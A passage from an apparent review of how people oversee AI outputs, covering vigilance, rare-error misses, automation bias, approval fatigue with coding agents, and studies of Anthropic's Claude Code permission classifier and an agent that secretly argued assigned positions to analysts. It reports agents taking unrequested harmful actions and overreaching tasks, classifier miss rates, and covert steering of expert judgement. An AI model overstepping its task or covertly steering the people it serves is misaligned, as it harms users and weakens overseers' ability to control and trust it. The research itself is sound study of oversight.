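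Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study measures the group's rate, not any individual's. The result of roughly 14% could mean that a seventh of the testers read every prompt and the others read none, or that everyone read about one prompt in seven. Choosing reviewers better could help an employer in the first case but not in the second.

Anthropic was also promoting the check that performed better, and it published the result in the announcement that made this check the default. A detection rate alone can make a check look better than it is, since one that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The company's March figures suggest that this check was more selective, blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But in the same tests it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, somewhat worse than the 11% it missed in the experiment.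 Anthropic wrote then that the check was "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The August study compares it with typical clicking, so it can't show how the check would compare with a careful reviewer.

In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, and points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Willison also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about protection from hidden malicious instructions. The 13.6% figure needs independent confirmation too.

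Anthropic also studied real work by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had their own projects at stake, which answers part of the objection to the experiment. But they had chosen their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because their work is riskier.

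### Lay people do better on plainer questions

Review was much more effective in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They blocked about 60% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, which gives a *D* of about 0.54. Their decisions took only about eight seconds each but still depended heavily on the action under review.

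Their approvals varied a great deal from one unrequested action to another.

| Unrequested action | Approved by |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

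Several differences could explain why these participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts and weren't doing a programming task at the same time. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, so they didn't have to decipher shell commands. More than a third of the actions were overreach, which gave participants frequent reasons to refuse, whereas bad outputs are usually much rarer in practice.

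The definition of a bad output also differs between the two studies. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it. Someone who approved the call to the airport may have read the prompt and thought the call was a good idea, but approving a plainly dangerous command is harder to explain as a preference.

But some participants approved things they had earlier ruled out. Another group of 35 people set general rules before the day began, choosing whether the assistant should act freely, ask first or never act in each of four areas, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about overreach, they approved it 66.8% of the time. In 56 of these cases, the participant had answered "never" to a matching example before the simulation, yet they approved in 24 of them. They may have changed their minds once they saw the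 details, or given in to a pending prompt. Yan cautions that the experiment can't identify why this group approved more.

### What developers choose to look at

Surveys of developers suggest that approval without much checking is common, though they rely on self-reports. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of agent action, and 64% of respondents said they often approve at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services. "Without close review" is broader than "automatic" because it includes quick but competent checks.

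Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Of those who carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. However, developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line displays of changes) were more careful about four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands.

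Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who follow such news are also more candid about their habits. Respondents can overstate how careful they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

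Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who mostly reviewed finished work and chose what to look at based on what was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on. Another, building a prototype for a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild".

Between these extremes, they looked at something easier to check than the code. Several read the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it, which may be one reason users of Claude Code reject so many plans. One looked over the name and inputs of each new function and asked the agent about any that seemed out of place. Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. These checks catch some errors but miss others. A reviewer who reads only the plan will approve work that departs from it, and one who looks only at a function's name and inputs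 will miss a wrong formula inside, while two agents can make the same mistake.

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent while it worked. That seems to conflict with the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 57% said they watch an agent's output and intervene when needed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that their participants rarely watched because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The researchers held the interviews in July and August 2025, and agents have since taken on much longer jobs, where an early mistake can spoil hours of work.

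Developers working in areas they didn't know tended to trust the agent because they could not judge its work. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Even after reading every line, this developer would probably have approved a mistake that only an experienced Go programmer could see.

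## Why reviewers stop checking

Many reviewers read less of each AI output as they review more of them. Some are tired or distracted, but others have concluded, often correctly, that the next output will be fine. Employers need to know the reason, because a rest break can help a tired reviewer but won't persuade someone who has decided that checking isn't worth the time.

### Attention over a long watch

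Mackworth's observers began to miss signals within half an hour, but how much performance declines depends on the task. *Memory Load and Event Rate Control Sensitivity Decrements in Sustained Attention* (Parasuraman, 1979) found that people got worse at telling signals from other events when they had to compare each event with a standard held in memory and the events came quickly. A recruiter who checks a fast queue of applications against a remembered list of requirements may therefore start making mistakes sooner than one who keeps the list on the screen.

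The signals in such experiments also vanish quickly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts them with medical screening, where the image stays in view until the expert moves on. An observer whose attention lapses for two seconds may miss a signal entirely, but a reviewer who notices the lapse can look again. Mackworth's figures are therefore a poor guide to how fast a reviewer's performance will decline when checking AI outputs. Anthropic's testers also detected less as their sessions went on, but by then they had seen dozens of harmless prompts, so fatigue may not be the reason.

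### Rare errors

Even a fresh reviewer can miss errors because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had observers look for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, report that those observers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did.

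The effect also appears in professionals at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a separate session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session, according to the news summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The radiologists presumably knew that the later session was a test, which may explain part of the gap.

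People can miss most targets when the targets are very rare. Players looking for illegal items in a game spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Reviewers may miss rare errors because they have raised their criterion, the bar for rejection. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should reject an output only if the evidence favours "bad" over "good" by a ratio of at least

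((1 − *e*) / *e*) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a missed error),

where *e* is the error rate. If both mistakes cost the same, this ratio is 1 when half the outputs are bad and 99 when one in a hundred is. For a reviewer with a *d′* of 2, raising the bar that far would cut the detection rate from 84% to about 10%. That may be sensible for typing errors, but it would be a terrible policy for cancers, where a miss costs far more than a false alarm. Airports work against the tendency by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images that screeners see.

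*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people consistently required more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no consistent change. The shift in how much evidence they required was larger when they learned after every decision whether they had been right. Reviewers rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the effect in workplaces. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished.

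Some of these misses happen because people answer too quickly to stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to find tools among other objects, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. When tools appeared in 2% of the pictures, people without the key missed 31% of them, compared with 10% for people with it. They had often recognised the tool just too late to avoid answering "absent". Participants took less than three seconds per picture on average, so the result probably applies less to a radiologist who spends a minute on a scan, but it may well apply to a programmer who clicks through permission prompts. A coding agent that waited a few seconds before deleting anything would give that programmer time to cancel.

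Other misses happen because people are thinking about something else. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls and asked them, after a quarter of the searches, whether their minds had been on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that sensitivity doesn't change, since people who aren't paying attention should be worse at telling a T from an L. Rare targets in this experiment appeared in 10% of the pictures, so the result may not hold for errors that occur in 1% of outputs or fewer.

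### A run of correct outputs

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested for complacency in a simple flight simulator. People steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. People caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant and about four fifths when it kept changing. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When watching the engine was their only task, people caught nearly all the faults the system missed, however reliable it was.

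A programmer who writes code while an agent works in another window is in much the same position as the people who had to steer. Giving reviewers nothing else to do may help, though rare errors will still be a problem. Using a less reliable system only partly helps. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports a study in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

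Reliable automation may make people complacent for some reason other than distraction. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested 16 volunteers at a French aerospace laboratory and found no link between mind wandering and the automation's reliability. An experiment this small could easily have missed a moderate effect, though.

A run of correct outputs is evidence that the next one will be correct, but reviewers can overestimate how strong that evidence is. A radiologist who has carefully checked a tool's readings of 200 scans and found no mistakes can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1.5%. In general, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of outputs checked without finding an error. Outputs that the radiologist approved without looking don't count towards that number. A reviewer who stops checking also stops finding errors, and may mistake that for proof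 that the tool has improved.

### Alerts that are nearly always harmless

Hospitals have studied how doctors respond to frequent software alerts that rarely need their attention. Prescribing systems alert doctors to problems such as drug interactions and allergies, but doctors can override the alerts and prescribe anyway. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

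Like an approval rate, an override rate doesn't show whether the decisions were good. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors overrode 53%. Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%. But when the researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides, they judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones. Doctors had plausibly learned from many useless warnings to dismiss the useful ones as well.

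Repetition seems to matter more than workload. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Acceptance also fell when they had already seen the reminders for the same patient. But clinicians showed no sign of tiring of a newly introduced alert over time. A software firm might therefore gain more by removing pointless permission prompts than by giving programmers fewer tasks.

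*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for the same habit among users of AI agents. It is a position paper with no new measurements. An agent's prompts also differ from drug alerts, because a prescribing system issues an alert when it detects a possible problem, whereas many agents require approval for whole classes of action whether or not anything looks wrong.

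### When a check is worth its cost

A reviewer may also skip checks after weighing what they cost. Leaving aside good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects, a check pays when

error rate × detection rate × loss from a bad output > cost of the check.

Suppose a bank loses $500 on each bad output that gets through, its reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones, and each check costs 50 cents in staff time. Checking saves money as long as more than one output in 800 is bad.

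| Error rate | Value of a check | Sensible choice | Bad outputs that get through, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $4.00 | Check | 200 |
| 1 in 500 | $0.80 | Check | 40 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.40 | Skip | 100 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $0.08 | Skip | 20 |

Even a reviewer who does the arithmetic correctly therefore checks a better AI less. When the AI improves from one error in 500 outputs to one in 1,000, the number of bad outputs that get through rises from 40 to 100. The bank is still better off because its average cost per output, including checking, falls from 70 cents to 50, but the extra errors may harm customers.

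Reviewers can also shorten a check instead of skipping it. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who searches a draft for an error, with the chance of having missed it shrinking steadily as time passes. The best time to spend is

checking time = *κ* × ln(*q* / *q*†),

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *q* is the share of drafts with an error, and *q*† is the share below which checking no longer pays. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and letting it through costs ten hours. That puts *q*† at about 0.85%.

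Under this rule, a better AI reduces checking time but not the share of drafts that go out with an error, which stays at *q*† until the AI is good enough for the worker to stop checking. For example, if the AI's error rate falls from 50% to 5%, the worker saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but 0.85% of drafts still go out with an error.

All this assumes that the worker knows the AI's error rate. In the same example, someone who thinks an AI errs a tenth as often as it does can save about 12 minutes per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Someone who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses only about seven minutes. Lijo tested the effect of too much trust on an AI reviewer, which is weak evidence about people. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the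 nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, instead of none.

### When someone else bears the loss

The bank's reviewer may have much less to lose than the bank. Suppose a missed error costs the reviewer a tenth of the $500 it costs the bank, perhaps through a smaller bonus. At an error rate of one in 100, a check is then worth $4 to the bank but only 40 cents to the reviewer, who has to put in 50 cents' worth of effort. The reviewer will skip it even though the check is worth making, and the bank will be $3.50 worse off on average for each output.

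Paying reviewers for accuracy gets more expensive as the AI improves. If the bank pays a bonus for every output that turns out to be right, a reviewer who never checks will still collect it nearly every time. To make a 50-cent check worthwhile, the bonus would have to be $62.50 if the AI makes one error in 100 outputs, and $625 if it makes one in 1,000. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of getting people to make any effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

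The bank could pay reviewers specifically for checking. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a reward for verification restores checking among workers who are moderately good at it but have little reason of their own to do it. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offers some experimental support for rewards, reporting that they reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. But checking is hard to observe, since a reviewer can open a file and leave it on the screen without reading it.

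### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested whether people put in less effort when the AI is better. In the model behind the experiment, a recruiter can be certain of making the right decision by investigating an application, which takes a fixed amount of effort. The recruiter does this only when the AI's signal leaves enough doubt. A more precise AI leaves less doubt, so the recruiter investigates fewer applications. The loss from less effort may then exceed the gain from better advice.

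Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each for mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost all of the time. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20. The table gives estimates from each recruiter's last 32 applications.

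| AI's accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Almost 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

The evidence on time is much stronger than the evidence on accuracy. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They were also one percentage point more accurate than recruiters with the 85% AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). On a second measure, which also took account of how confident recruiters were, the difference was of borderline significance. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each application as those with no AI, which suggests that the weaker AI increased recruiters' effort rather than that the better one reduced it.

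Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the firm would have done better without the recruiters. The better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, while recruiters using it were right about 74% of the time. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that effort guarantees the right answer, but recruiters working alone were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Collins also points out that the instructions praised the better AI more warmly, so the wording may have affected recruiters as much as the accuracy figures did. The experiment gives firms a reason to monitor how reviewers respond to a better AI, but only a weak reason to buy a less accurate one.

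### More outputs than anyone can read

Even a conscientious reviewer can run out of time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition for proper review as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the time each needs and *C* is the reviewers' available time. If 200 loan files arrive each day and each needs six minutes, the bank needs 20 hours of review. One reviewer with seven hours can read 70 files properly or give each file about two minutes. If the reviewer reads 70 properly, catches 80% of the bad ones among them and approves the rest unread, the overall detection rate is 28%.

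Patent offices provide some evidence that reviewers check less when they have less time. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions left them with less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The number of applications can also jump suddenly, as it did in December 2025, when the Japan Patent Office received 82,188, about 2.7 times as many as in November. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

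Hiring more reviewers may only delay the problem. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years, and a one-time 95% cut in the workload delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth, for example by limiting how many applications each person may submit, can delay it much longer. These figures are only arithmetic, because Naito did not fit the model to any real office. The model is meant for fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents, lawsuits and academic papers. A hospital's scans are limited by its number of patients, so its reviewers have a better chance of keeping up.

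Mitchell and colleagues point out that an AI agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than its user can meaningfully review them, while the user is also trying to do their own work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that oversight of several interacting agents can reach its limit before people can intervene.

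Employers may be reluctant to admit how long proper checking takes. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, of the George Washington University School of Business, imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. With that much checking, the bank might as well have prepared the documents by hand. A manager who has promised savings from the agent will be tempted to allow much less time for verification.

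### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who rely on AI may also lose the ability to find errors, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a job with AI may never acquire that ability. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong use a mathematical model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) to show that more AI assistance can lower productivity through its effect on people's skills.

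The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen, but the doctor still has to find the ones they miss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced such a tool in late 2021. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, although its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

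But the study was observational, and the AI wasn't the only thing that changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. That would be surprising if lost skill were the whole explanation, because the AI should have made up for at least some of the loss.

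Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks, a habit that might disappear after a few weeks without the tool. A randomised trial could settle much of this by giving the AI to only some of the doctors for several months and comparing how well all of them do without it afterwards.

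## Why attentive reviewers still follow the AI, or overrule it wrongly

A reviewer with the time and skill to check an output can still approve a bad one, because people sometimes follow an AI's suggestion even after seeing evidence against it. Reviewers also reject some correct outputs.

### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides automation bias into two types. In *weak automation bias*, a person follows the system without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. In *strong automation bias*, the person knows about that evidence and follows the system anyway. The two radiologists described earlier approved the same wrong reading, but the one who never studied the scan shows weak bias, while the one who noticed the pale area and deferred to the tool shows strong bias.

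Jovchevski and colleagues think that weak bias resembles complacency and may amount to negligence. They object to strong bias because the person gives up a judgement they had a duty to make.

Both types require contrary evidence that the person could have checked. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction when no instrument contradicts it has made a mistake but isn't biased. The same is true of people whose workload leaves no time to check. One example is Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli military in Gaza. Analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some of the targets. Jovchevski and colleagues, who give this example, argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system and not to automation bias.

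In a 1992 experiment that the paper describes, pilots faced an engine fire in a simulator, and an automated checklist told them to shut down the engine that wasn't burning. Three quarters of them did so, although cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. A quarter of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same error. These figures don't distinguish between types of bias, since some pilots may never have looked at the instruments. Strong bias seems more likely in a 2003 case, when US Patriot missile crews in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The operators had seen that some of their displays were wrong but still acted on the system's classification.

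Some psychologists think automation bias comes from using the system's advice as a shortcut to save effort, while others think it comes from trusting the system too much. Earlier experiments suggest that both are partly right. When contrary information was easy to get, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow wrong advice, so excessive trust may explain more of this strong form of the bias. When the information was harder to get, attention and effort mattered more than such beliefs, so saving effort may explain more of the weak form.

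### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

You can't tell from agreement alone whether a reviewer follows the AI, like Ben, or the facts, like Anna. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin separated the two by randomizing what the AI would recommend. Fifty professional analysts worked with the coding agent Claude Code on a realistic statistical task. They had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end its advisory service for members. The board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

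The analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing data or hiding results, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. The table combines the options that Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment* with the agreement rates that the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) gives in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*.

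| Choice | Options | Analysts who went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or larger producers count more | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time in the two groups of farms, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

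Analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from the coin flips alone. The main registered measure was how much more often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the other. The trial estimated this difference at 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83), which matches the 86% − 14% expected if agreement was the same for both options. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

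Analysts who already had a view often gave it up when the agent disagreed. In 38 cases, they stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in one short sentence.

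A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent would favour expanding or ending the service. This had less effect: 54% of analysts recommended expansion when the agent favoured it and 36% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). By then, the four earlier choices had already strongly influenced the recommendation, because each could move the estimated gain by several percentage points. Among analysts who recommended either expanding or ending the service, the agent's leanings on those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time, so the forecast has a skill of 0.54 on the scale used for Anna and Ben. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect.

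### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained each choice without being able to reread their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident as the rest, with average ratings of 71 and 73 out of 100, respectively.

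The agent stated its arguments openly and the analysts could have disputed them, so it goes too far to call this classic subliminal manipulation, as the economist Alex Imas did, according to 新智元. The analysts may also have repeated the agent's arguments because they found them convincing. The questions asked why they had chosen one option over the other, so they could answer honestly without saying who had suggested it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

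Either way, a manager who reads such an explanation can't tell whose judgement it reflects. Turner similarly concludes that asking people to disclose how much they relied on AI doesn't give a complete picture of its influence.

### When neither option is wrong

Researchers usually call deference an error when the advice was wrong. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that this approach assumes a right answer, which the four choices did not have. An analyst who followed the agent's suggestion to measure yield per hectare made no mistake, and neither did one who measured yield per unit of cost. The detection rate and the false rejection rate have no meaning here, because there are no bad outputs to detect. It may also be reasonable for someone with no strong preference to accept a good argument from a colleague or a machine.

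The deference is still a problem for a board that hired an analyst for independent judgement, because the board may think it is getting a second opinion when it is mostly getting the agent's. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that reviewing decisions only for errors won't reveal this influence, since nothing about the decision is wrong.

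The problem grows when many analysts use the same agent. In a separate test without assigned leanings, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten teams that each followed it would probably reach similar conclusions, and a reader could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the researchers warned this could create a false consensus and make AI safety reviews less independent.

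In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position. This made its task easier, because many analysts probably had no view to defend yet. The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

This agent was instructed to argue for one side, so an ordinary agent might have less influence. The analysts were also experienced in the methods but new to farming, so they had little knowledge of their own to check its arguments against. Almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, although a study of 50 people could easily miss moderate differences. Anthropic registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started,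 but that is a minor concern for an effect this large.

### Analysts who worked without the agent

Another 11 analysts chose to do the same task without AI. According to 新智元, graders who didn't know which analysts had used the agent found errors serious enough to invalidate the result in 6 of the 11 unaided analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 done with the agent. The unaided analysts took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent.

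Chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap in errors. But the analysts chose whether to use the agent, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in how seriously they took the task. And because only 11 analysts worked unaided, the true error rate for unaided analysts like these could plausibly be from about 23% to 83%.

Even so, these figures make it hard to recommend that experts stop using agents. The agent may have prevented mistakes in code and method, where there are right answers, while also making choices that were a matter of judgement. A board might reasonably prefer an analysis that leans towards the agent's choices to one with a coding error that invalidates it.

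### Physicians and a failing AI

Unlike the analysts' task, classifying heart sounds has right answers. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study of this task, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The study gave 48 physicians an AI to help them classify the sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

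Neely stresses that the physicians did not reliably override the AI even when it was always wrong. But they still answered 58% of cases correctly in the final block. Every correct answer there had to contradict the AI, so they must have rejected its advice at least that often. Ben, who follows the AI's suggestion 95% of the time, would have scored 5% at most.

The first block also contains signs of the opposite error, rejecting correct advice. If the physicians were right 81% of the time and the AI 90%, the physicians made 19 mistakes per 100 sounds and the AI made 10. Even if they followed all 10 of the AI's mistakes, they must have rejected correct advice at least 9 times.

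The experiment can't show exactly how much harm the AI did. The researchers deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in the final block, which may have made the sounds harder to classify with or without AI. The AI's reliability also fell in a fixed order across the blocks, so the physicians received the worst advice when they were most tired. About 38% of the physicians were still in training, and real AI systems seldom fail so completely.

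Requiring reviewers to form their own view before they see the AI's answer is a common proposal for reducing deference. The physicians who had to do this were right 52% of the time in the final block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

### Experience and written reasons

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers wrote suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

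| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. All of them had the image in front of them, so workload or missing information can't easily explain the result. But the experiment doesn't show whether they overlooked the contrary evidence or saw it and deferred to the AI. It also compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of each gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave.

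Very skilled people may even be more at risk. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated tool. It also describes an experiment, involving no AI, in which estate agents valued homes whose listed prices the researchers had altered. The listed prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement. The agents' explanations resemble those of the analysts in Anthropic's trial.

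Studies disagree about who benefits most from AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, on finding collapsed lungs, argues from earlier experiments that junior doctors gain most from correct suggestions and lose most from wrong ones. But its data show emergency specialists improving by 42.6 points on subtle cases. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists and found that years of experience did not reliably predict who would benefit. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior staff will catch the AI's mistakes, or that its junior staff will gain the most from it.

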